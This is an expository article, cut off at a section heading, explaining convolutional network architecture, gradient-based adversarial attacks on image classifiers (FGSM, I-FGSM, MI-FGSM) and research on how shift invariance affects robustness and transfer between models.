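# How the built-in assumptions of convolutional image networks help adversarial perturbations transfer between models

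## Convolutional networks, adversarial perturbations and transfer attacks

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition model that slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across a picture and records how strongly each spot matches them. Such networks came to dominate computer vision after 2012 and remain widely used. A well-known weakness is that someone with access to a network's internals can compute a tiny change to a photograph that makes the network mislabel it. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with a case in which a network recognises a panda in the original picture but identifies a different animal in the altered copy, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

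A perturbation computed on one network often fools others that the attacker has never examined. Researchers call this transferability, and they disagree about its cause. Convolutional networks share built-in assumptions about images, which may lead them to rely on the same fragile patterns. Other proposed causes are shared training data, shared training methods, and the smoothness of the network the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

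### One convolution by hand

Take a 5 by 5 greyscale image whose two left columns are black (0) and whose three right columns are white (1), together with a 3 by 3 filter for vertical edges:

$$
X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

To calculate the first output value, we place the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add the nine products. The weights of −1 fall on black pixels and contribute nothing, and the weights of +1 fall on white pixels and contribute 3, so the sum is 3. Moving the filter one step to the right gives 3 again. After another step, the filter covers only white pixels, and the sum is −3 + 3 = 0. All rows of the image are the same, so every row of the output is 3, 3, 0.

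This 3 by 3 output is a feature map. Its values are large where brightness rises from left to right and zero where the picture is uniform. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, each row becomes 0, 3, 3. The response moves with the edge, a property called shift equivariance.

A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every pixel, would need 25 × 9 = 225 weights to turn this image into nine outputs. The convolution is a special case of that layer because 144 of the 225 weights are fixed at zero and the other 81 repeat the same nine numbers. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) write out such a matrix for a smaller image in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A fully connected layer could in principle learn this matrix from data, but a convolutional layer can learn only matrices with this pattern of zeros and repeats.

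That restriction is an example of an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) note in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that a model cannot learn complex patterns if its set of possible functions is too narrow, and can overfit its training data if the set is too wide.

### From a filter to a classifier

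A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each produces its own feature map. Each filter in the next layer takes all of those maps as input, so a 3 by 3 filter applied to 64 maps has 576 weights. A colour photograph enters the network as three maps, one each for red, green and blue.

The filter need not move one pixel at a time. Its step length is the stride, and designers often add a border of zeros, the padding, so that the filter can reach the edge of the image. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, padding $p$ and stride $s$, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

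$$
o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1 .
$$

The output in the example above has width 3. A stride of 2 would reduce it to 2, while adding one ring of zeros around the input and using a stride of 1 would keep the original width of 5.

After the convolution, most networks apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The edge filter gives −3 where white turns to black, and ReLU changes that to 0. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map, however many layers it had.

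Pooling shrinks a feature map by replacing each small window with one number, usually its maximum or average. The maximum of the example map is 3 both before and after the edge moves, so in this case pooling turns shift equivariance into shift invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input shifts.

An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. Receptive fields grow with depth. After two 3 by 3 layers, each output has a receptive field of 5 by 5 pixels, or 7 by 7 if the first layer has a stride of 2. Early layers therefore respond to small local patterns, and later layers respond to combinations of those patterns over larger areas.

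Networks of the ResNet family also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, giving $z_{i+1}=z_i+F(z_i)$, where $F$ is the convolutions inside the block. The added $z_i$ gives derivatives a direct path back through the network, which makes very deep networks trainable and matters for several attacks. After the last block, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network of this family, this reduces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 to 2,048 numbers. A final linear layer turns these numbers into one score per class, the logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

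Vision transformers, the main alternative, cut a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The same linear map turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and the model adds a code for the patch's position. The following layers use self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value from each token. Each layer compares a token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and updates the token with the weighted average of the values. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. Even the first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners of the image, which a convolutional network needs many layers to do. The attention step itself does not favour neighbouring patches, so the model has to learn from data which distances matter.

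### The attacker's problem

Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy $J(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is large when the model gives the true label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. Training does so by adjusting the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss:

$$
\max_{x'}\; J(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .
$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single pixel value. An $\ell_\infty$ constraint lets every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$, and the images that satisfy it form the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. Serban and colleagues explain that the $\ell_0$ norm instead counts altered pixels, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Research on transfer mostly uses $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon=16/255$, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps in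 a standard image file. This limit goes back at least to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which went no higher in its main experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label chosen in advance, which is harder and usually more useful to an attacker. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, many of them closely related. Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

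Attacks also differ in the access they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. In a query-based attack, the attacker doesn't need the model's internals, but submits many slightly different images and uses the scores or labels that come back to guide the next changes. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image without contacting the victim model, by running a white-box attack on a surrogate, a model they fully control. They then give the finished image to the victim model.

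Some attacks refine a transferred perturbation with a few queries to the target model. In *TransferBench*, Brau et al. (2025) tested such hybrid attacks in 17 settings, on ImageNet and on the small-image collection CIFAR-10, and found that the queries brought little or no benefit over attacks without them. Most of the hybrids' success therefore seems to come from transfer.

Transfer was first reported in networks without convolution. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained small fully connected networks on them. They then used a general-purpose optimiser to find the smallest perturbations that made one network misclassify every test image. These perturbations caused an error rate of 26.2 per cent in a network with different layer sizes trained on the same half, and 5.9 per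 cent in a network with identical layer sizes trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength caused between 2 and 3 per cent. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rates rose to 98 and 43 per cent, while equally strong noise still caused under 3 per cent.

Transfer does not require convolution, so convolution can at most strengthen or shape it. In this small test, changing the training images reduced transfer much more than changing the layer sizes did, but all the networks were of one general type, so the experiment did not test larger differences in design. Szegedy and colleagues had only a first qualitative impression that convolutional networks "may behave similarly".

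### Three gradient attacks

The optimiser of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$
x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).
$$

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near $x$. If pixel $i$ has gradient $g_i$ and moves by $\eta_i$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i\eta_i$. The attacker may move each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, so the best choice is $+\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full $\epsilon$, however small that gradient is.

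The edge filter shows how tiny changes add up. It has six non-zero weights, so moving each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight raises the response by $6\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=16/255$ that is about 0.38, compared with a response of 3 for a full black-to-white edge. But a sum over $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$ can grow by $\epsilon m n$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They also argued that adversarial examples transfer because different networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a simple linear-softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 per cent of the time.

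FGSM evidently works even though the linear account behind it is not exactly true. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and on the linear account an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces along the line between the two and found many boundaries, more than along random directions.

Since the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this version, now known as I-FGSM (iterative FGSM):

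$$
x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\big)\Big).
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The original version also kept values inside the valid range of 0 to 255. It changed pixels by one brightness level per step and took 20 steps for $\epsilon=16$. Later work usually sets $\alpha=\epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step changes it in the same direction.

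I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, yet its perturbations transfer worse than those of plain FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, watched success against other models fall as they raised the number of steps from one to ten. They read this as overfitting: the steps follow the surrogate's loss into peaks that other models do not share. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds a running memory of past gradients:

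$$
g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad
x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big),\qquad g_0=0 .
$$

Gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so dividing each one by its $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, puts them on a common scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu=0$, while at $\mu=1$, where Dong and colleagues found transfer to be best, $g$ is the sum of all normalised gradients so far.

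Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over four steps are 3, −1, 3 and −1. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With $\mu=1$, the running sums are 3, 2, 5 and 4, all positive, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up four times. Momentum therefore favours directions that persist across steps over those that fluctuate. Dong and colleagues compare the procedure to training a model, with the perturbation as the weights and transfer as generalisation to new data. Momentum is also known to help in training.

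Some of the gain may come from a larger perturbation instead of a better direction, as they also mention. The same toy pixel suggests why: MI-FGSM leaves pixels further from their starting values, so its perturbations are larger in $\ell_2$ norm although both methods respect the same $\epsilon$. The usual $\ell_\infty$ comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### A common benchmark

Papers on transfer attacks have often compared a new method with weak or mismatched competitors. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, collected more than a hundred attacks and tested them by category under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-type images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, with $\epsilon=16/255$. Untargeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks took 300 steps. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless they noted otherwise,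 and most of the other attacks used MI-FGSM as their default optimiser. They tested each perturbed image on 13 models.

| Model | Kind | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | residual connections; the usual surrogate |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | plain stack of 3 by 3 filters |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | lightweight filters that treat each channel separately |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | filters of several sizes side by side |
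| ViT | transformer | the basic design described above |
| PiT | transformer | pooling between stages |
| Swin | transformer | attention inside local windows |
| Visformer | hybrid | convolution in early stages, attention later |
| AT | defence | training on adversarial examples |
| HGD | defence | a denoising network in front of the classifier |
| RS | defence | a vote over many noisy copies of the image |
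| NRP | defence | a network trained to remove perturbations |
| DiffPure | defence | added noise, which a diffusion model then removes |

Wang and colleagues classify Visformer as a vision transformer, but its early convolutional stages make it a poor test of transfer to models without convolution. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, its own column is a white-box result, which leaves only three convolutional victims. The benchmark includes that column in its averages, which raises the MI-FGSM average from 33.1 per cent over the other 12 models to 38.3 per cent over all 13.

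The three attacks above behave much as the older papers described. These are their success rates, in per cent, with perturbations computed on ResNet-50:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 |

Iterating the attack doubles its success rate on the surrogate model but lowers it by a third or more on the victim models. Adding momentum, as MI-FGSM does, recovers that loss and gains a few more percentage points, though even MI-FGSM succeeds only 14.5 per cent of the time against the basic ViT.

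The attack success rate in this benchmark is the share of perturbed images that a model labels incorrectly, including those it would have misclassified without the perturbation. Dong and colleagues avoided counting such errors by using only images that all their models classified correctly. Wang and colleagues make no such correction in their formula and list no error rates for unperturbed images. The effect is clearest with the defences. I-FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks on other models, has a success rate of 5.9 per cent against HGD but 39.7 per cent against the adversarially trained model, which was trained to resist such attacks. Adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, so most of that 39.7 per cent is probably ordinary error. These rates are therefore safer for comparing attacks on the same model than for comparing different models.

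With 1,000 images, a rate near 50 per cent has a sampling error of about three points either way, so gaps of a point or two between attacks mean little. The rate also doesn't measure how wrong the new label is, how visible the perturbation is within the $\epsilon$ limit, or how much computing the attack took. Two practical details can also change the rate. Wang and colleagues warn that newer releases of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones, and that some studies test perturbed images as unrounded decimals, whereas a real attacker would first have to save them as ordinary image files.

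## What local, shared filters assume about images

A convolutional layer fixes some weights at zero and repeats the others across the image, so it has far fewer weights to learn than a fully connected layer. These constraints also build in assumptions about what matters in an image before training begins.

### Four assumptions

Locality is the assumption that nearby pixels are related. A single 3 by 3 layer built on it cannot compare the left edge of a picture with the right edge.

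Weight sharing is the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. It rules out a filter that detects vertical edges in the top half of the picture and horizontal edges in the bottom half. A network can have both detectors, but it must run both over the whole image. This is wasteful for passport photographs, where the eyes are always at about the same height.

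A layer that turns 64 feature maps of 56 by 56 into another 64 maps of the same size has 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 inputs and the same number of outputs. If it were fully connected, it would need the square of that number, about 40 billion weights. With locality alone, each output has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, which reduces the total by a factor of about 350, to about 116 million. Sharing those weights across all 3,136 positions reduces the total by a further factor of 3,136, to 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864.

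Pooling adds the assumption that a pattern's exact position does not matter. Max pooling over 2 by 2 windows passes on the largest of four responses without recording which position it came from. Global average pooling discards position altogether, so the final classifier receives the same value whether a response came from the top left or the bottom right, and whether one strong response or many weak ones produced the average. The classifier can use the arrangement of two parts only if an earlier filter had a receptive field large enough to cover both.

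Finally, stacking layers assumes that large patterns consist of useful smaller ones. Three stacked 3 by 3 layers cover the same 7 by 7 area as one large filter, and with 64 channels they need about 111,000 weights instead of 201,000. But everything the third layer computes has to pass through the first two, which describe small patches. This suits objects made of recognisable parts. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) cites reports that units in many trained networks act as part detectors. Stacking is less suited to patterns whose small pieces carry no information separately, such as a match between two distant patches of noise. A deep network can still represent such a pattern, but it needs enough channels to do so.

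### What the assumptions buy

A sufficiently wide fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, so any advantage of convolution has to come from which function training finds. Li, Zhang and Arora (*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, 2020) proved that the advantage can be very large. In one of their tasks, each input is a row of $d$ pixels, all black except two white ones, and the label depends on whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them.

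Before training, a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Standard training methods would do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The network must therefore learn from examples which pixels are neighbours, and Li and colleagues show that it needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. The best-fitting two-layer convolutional network makes no errors, with probability $1-\delta$, after $\log_2(1/\delta)+2$ examples. Nine examples are enough for 99 per cent certainty, however long the row is.

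The convolutional part of this result applies to the network that fits the examples best, which gradient descent may not find. For a different task, Li and colleagues prove an even wider gap, in which fully connected networks need on the order of $d^2$ examples and a convolutional network needs only a constant number. In that case, gradient descent on the second layer is enough to train the convolutional network.

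### From equivariance to invariance

Weight sharing makes a convolution exactly shift-equivariant. Write $x[n]$ for pixel $n$ of a one-dimensional image and $T_s$ for a shift by $s$ pixels, so that $(T_sx)[n]=x[n-s]$. Let the shift be circular, meaning that pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other. For a filter $w$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
(w*T_sx)[n]&=\textstyle\sum_k w[k]\,x[n+k-s]\\
&=(w*x)[n-s]=(T_s(w*x))[n].
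\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because $w[k]$ does not depend on $n$, which is weight sharing. The proof does not use locality. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it preserves equivariance, and a stack of convolution and ReLU layers is equivariant too.

If $r$ is the final feature map and $N$ its length, global average pooling turns equivariance into invariance, because a shift only changes the order of the terms in the sum:

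$$
\frac1N\sum_n r[n-s]=\frac1N\sum_n r[n].
$$

Azulay and Weiss stress that this guarantee covers every pattern, including patterns unlike anything in the training data.

### How stride and padding break the guarantee

The proof requires the filter to visit every position, and a stride of 2 skips half of them in each direction. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max pooling. Replacing each successive pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 with its maximum gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average doubles from 0.5 to 1, so even global average pooling no longer removes the effect of the shift.

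Shifts by a multiple of the stride still preserve equivariance, but the strides of successive layers multiply. ResNet-50 reduces a width of 224 to 7, a factor of 32, so exact equivariance can hold for only one in 32² = 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang found that every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant, and that each subsampling step doubled the period at which equivariance held. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling makes VGG models far less sensitive to shifts, but that their accuracy still varies periodically, peaking where the shift lines up with the pooling stride and dipping in between.

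Zhang's remedy is to take the maximum at every position, blur the result and only then discard positions. In the example this gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 four times after it, and both average 0.75. On ImageNet, the blur raised ResNet-50's agreement between shifted copies of an image by up to 2.1 percentage points, and its accuracy by up to 0.9. (Blurring also changes which frequencies a network responds to.)

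Blurring before subsampling only partly removes the sensitivity to small shifts, because a later ReLU can bring it back. Azulay and Weiss start with a single bright pixel, blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second value. Depending on where the pixel was, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, but a ReLU that passes only values above 5 removes the first row and leaves a response in the second.

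*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) changed which pixels a downsampling layer keeps. A layer with stride 2 can keep any of four interleaved grids of pixels, and an ordinary layer always keeps the same one. The paper's layer keeps the grid whose values have the largest norm. A shifted image contains the same four grids in a different order, so the layer picks the same content again. With this change, the share of images that an ImageNet ResNet-18 labelled the same way after a circular shift rose from 80.4 to 100 per cent. Accuracy on unshifted images rose from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent.

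Real shifts are not circular, because when a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the picture and another enters. Padding also makes a filter's output depend on position. When a 3 by 3 filter of ones slides over an all-white image with a border of zeros, the output is 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. The output therefore shows where the border is, even though the image is uniform, and each further layer carries that information one pixel further inwards. Chaman and Dokmanić explain that small differences near the boundary grow and spread from layer to layer, until invariance fails even without stride. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, their method reached 95.1 per cent consistency on CIFAR-10, against 90.8 per cent for a standard ResNet-18.

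### How invariant trained networks are

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and checked whether the predicted label changed. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the label changed almost 30 per cent of the time for some networks. For ordinary crops, it changed about 6 per cent of the time for one standard version of ResNet-50. They attribute much of the difference to the training photographs, in which the subject is usually large and central. Training on randomly shifted crops trains a network to ignore shifts in similar images, but this carries over poorly to images with unusual compositions.

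Newer models are less sensitive to small shifts, but they are not invariant to them. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models on crops that imitate a small camera movement. A random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's label for 5.5 per cent of images, and an adversary choosing the worst one-pixel shift could change it for 13.6 per cent. For DINOv2, a transformer trained on many more images, the figures were 2.4 and 6.6 per cent.

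A basic vision transformer lacks the architectural guarantee of shift equivariance from its first layer. Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches breaks equivariance because it amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, as Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT*. The position codes also break it. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer to remove these and other obstacles, which raised its consistency under circular shifts from 91.4 to 99.5 per cent. Such guarantees have narrow benefits, though. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares strictly invariant models with looser variants and finds a clear advantage for strict invariance when the attacker shifts images circularly, but a much smaller difference under practical translations.

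Standard convolutional networks are therefore approximately invariant, and some transfer attacks exploit this by averaging gradients over shifted copies of an image.

### Why invariance can shrink the margin

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that ignoring small shifts in an image can make a network less robust to adversarial perturbations.

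The argument begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the $d$ pixels of an image $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total, $w\cdot x$, with a threshold. The weight vector $w$ has length 1 and is normal to the boundary between the classes, so moving an image along $w$ is the shortest way across. The margin is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest score in the other. The question is how large this margin can be if the classifier must give every circular shift of a training image the same label as the original.

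Over all $d$ shifts of an image $x$, each pixel value visits each position exactly once. The average score is therefore

$$
\frac1d\sum_{s} w\cdot x^{s}=\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)=f(w)\,f(x),
\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i ,
$$

where $x^s$ is $x$ shifted by $s$ pixels. The quantity $f(x)$ is mean brightness multiplied by $\sqrt d$, and engineers call it the DC component. Now take an image $a$ from the darker class and an image $b$ from the brighter one. The lowest score among the shifts of $b$ cannot exceed their average, and the highest score among the shifts of $a$ cannot fall below theirs, so

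$$
\min_s w\cdot b^{s}-\max_s w\cdot a^{s}\;\le\; f(w)\big(f(b)-f(a)\big)\;\le\; f(b)-f(a).
$$

The last step holds because $f(w)$ is at most 1 when $w$ has length 1. It equals 1 only if every weight is $1/\sqrt d$, which makes $w$ a constant image. With those weights, any image $x$ has the score $f(x)$ at every shift, so this classifier attains the bound. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only by mean brightness, and the best possible margin is the difference in $f$ between the darkest image of the bright class and the brightest image of the dark class.

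Singla and colleagues apply this to perhaps the simplest recognition problem. One class is a single grey image (all zeros) with one white dot (a 1), and the other is the same grey image with a black dot (a −1) in the same place. A classifier that doesn't have to be invariant can put all its weight on the dot's pixel, which gives a margin of 2. With invariance, $f$ is $1/\sqrt d$ for one image and $-1/\sqrt d$ for the other, so the margin falls to $2/\sqrt d$, which is 2/224, or about 0.009, for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

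The boundary lies halfway, so an attacker needs a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm only about 0.0045, instead of 1. In an ordinary image file with grey at 128 and white at 255, the white dot is 127 steps brighter than its surroundings. Darkening any 128 of the 50,175 background pixels by one step each outweighs that difference, so the classifier labels the dot black even though it is still plainly white.

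Trained networks behaved the same way. Fooling fully connected networks took an average $\ell_2$ change close to 1, and the "adversarial" images were plain grey because the attack had to erase the dot. Fooling a shift-invariant convolutional network took a change of only about $1/\sqrt d$, and the altered images looked just like the originals.

The shift invariance that makes the margin small also lets a classifier learn from fewer examples. Li and colleagues use the same dots in a warm-up example, but place them at every position. A shift-invariant classifier that is right about one white dot is right about all of them. A fully connected network trained by standard gradient descent on fewer than $d/2$ examples gets at least a quarter of new cases wrong, because a dot at a new position resembles none of the old ones.

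### The kernel theorem

The dot networks contained ReLUs, so the linear theorem alone does not explain their behaviour. Singla and colleagues' second theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width. Training in that limit is equivalent to kernel regression, in which the output for a new image $z$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture and how the weights are initialised.

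Let the training set consist of one image $x$ and its negative $-x$, with opposite labels. By symmetry their weights in the sum are equal and opposite, so the label of $z$ depends on the difference between its similarity to $x$ and its similarity to $-x$. For the fully connected network, the non-linear parts of the kernel $k$ cancel:

$$
k(z,x)-k(z,-x)=2\,z\cdot x .
$$

The boundary is therefore flat, with $x$ itself as its normal vector. For a convolutional network with circular padding and global average pooling, the kernel $K$ is the average of $k$ over every pairing of a patch of $z$ with a patch of $x$. With $q$ pixels per patch, the same cancellation gives

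$$
K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2}{d^2}\sum_{i,j} \bar z_i\cdot\bar x_j=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big),
$$

where $\bar z_i$ and $\bar x_j$ are the patches. Everything about $z$ has dropped out except its total brightness. The filter size $q$ enters only as a constant factor, so locality makes no difference to the boundary here. Averaging over positions is what shrinks the margin.

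The theorem applies only to networks with no bias terms and infinitely many filters, trained on two images that are exact negatives of each other. The total brightness of $x$ must also be non-zero. The effect appeared in the dot experiment even though those networks had finitely many filters, which suggests that it is somewhat more general than the proof.

### Experiments on real images

Singla and colleagues then attacked networks trained on five standard datasets, using $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that works like I-FGSM but starts from a random point. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they compared fully connected networks with one-layer convolutional networks whose stride of 1, circular padding and global average pooling made them exactly invariant to shifts. The two kinds had similar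 accuracy on ordinary images, but the fully connected networks kept more of it under attack, especially when the perturbations were large.

The most informative experiment varied only the padding, in networks with 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one. With more circular padding, each filter is applied at more positions. Consistency under random shifts rose from 18 per cent without padding to 98 per cent with the most padding, and the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. Locality cannot explain this trend, because the filters covered the whole image at every padding size.

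The remaining comparisons involve networks that differ in many other ways. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ResNets were more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under strong attack. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the consistency figures were as follows, in per cent:

| Dataset | Less invariant models | More invariant models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet 34.8; a sparse fully connected network 29.2 | five ResNets, all above 75 |
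| ImageNet | AlexNet 78.1 | other convolutional networks, all above 85 |
| ImageNet, after pretraining on a larger set | ViT-B/32 78.1; ViT-B/16 83.5 | two ResNets, 87.2 and 88.3 |

In every row the less invariant models were more robust. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, ends in large fully connected layers instead of global average pooling, which accounts for some of its low consistency. But it also differs from a ResNet in depth, accuracy and many other ways. The gap between ViT-B/16 and the nearest ResNet is also under four points. These comparisons are consistent with the theory, but the padding experiment is much stronger evidence for it.

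Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, found that changes including blurring before subsampling made VGG-11 and ResNet-50 more robust on small images, both to single-step attacks and to weak multi-step ones. Such blurring usually makes a network more shift-invariant, which on a simple reading of Singla and colleagues should make it easier to attack. But an attacker can exploit careless subsampling by concentrating on the pixels that survive it, and blurring prevents this. The changes also included a modified ReLU, so the results do not isolate the effect of invariance, but they do suggest that how a network achieves invariance matters. The effect of other symmetries is even less settled. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) starts from the hope that building in equivariance to rotation and scale will increase robustness, and describes the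 relationship as underexplored.

### A shared direction of weakness

Singla and colleagues attacked each network directly and did not study transfer, so what follows is an inference from the proof of their linear theorem, not one of their findings. In this toy case, the architecture alone fixes the direction of weakness, because the best shift-invariant linear classifier always has the constant image as its normal vector, up to sign, whatever the training images were, provided the classes are separable at all. If two such classifiers are trained on different photographs of the same two classes, and the same class is brighter in both sets, they differ only in their thresholds. Slightly darkening the whole image is then the most efficient attack on both, and a perturbation computed on one transfers to the other if it is large enough to cross both thresholds.

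A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only an image's mean brightness, but real networks can use other invariant quantities because they apply a non-linear step before averaging. For example, the circular rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same mean brightness, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, followed by ReLU and global averaging, gives 0.5 for the first row and 0.25 for the second, because it measures how often brightness rises. The result is exactly shift-invariant and does not change if every pixel becomes darker by the same amount.

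This freedom matters in an experiment by Singla and colleagues, who trained networks to distinguish odd-frequency sine waves from even-frequency ones, using signals of 2,000 values. Every complete sine wave averages zero, so brightness cannot separate the classes. With 50 signals per class, changing the convolutional network's answer took an average perturbation of 0.272, while changing the fully connected network's took only 0.129. When the classes consisted of random orthogonal signals, the order reversed, with 0.033 for the convolutional network and 0.113 for the fully connected one.

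Shift invariance may reduce robustness less for sine waves than for random signals because the shifts of a sine wave span fewer dimensions. They are all combinations of the same two waves, so invariance adds almost nothing to what the network must classify. The shifts of a random signal spread out in all 2,000 dimensions and leave little margin between the classes. In a further test on fully connected networks, the margin predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did. How much shift invariance reduces robustness thus depends on the images as well as the architecture.

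Convolutional networks are not completely invariant to shifts, which loosens the constraint further. Padding and stride can make a network respond differently to the same pattern at different positions, and training on centred photographs makes this more likely. Two networks with different strides or training data can therefore have different weak directions, even if both are mostly insensitive to small shifts.

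## How filters and pooling favour certain frequencies

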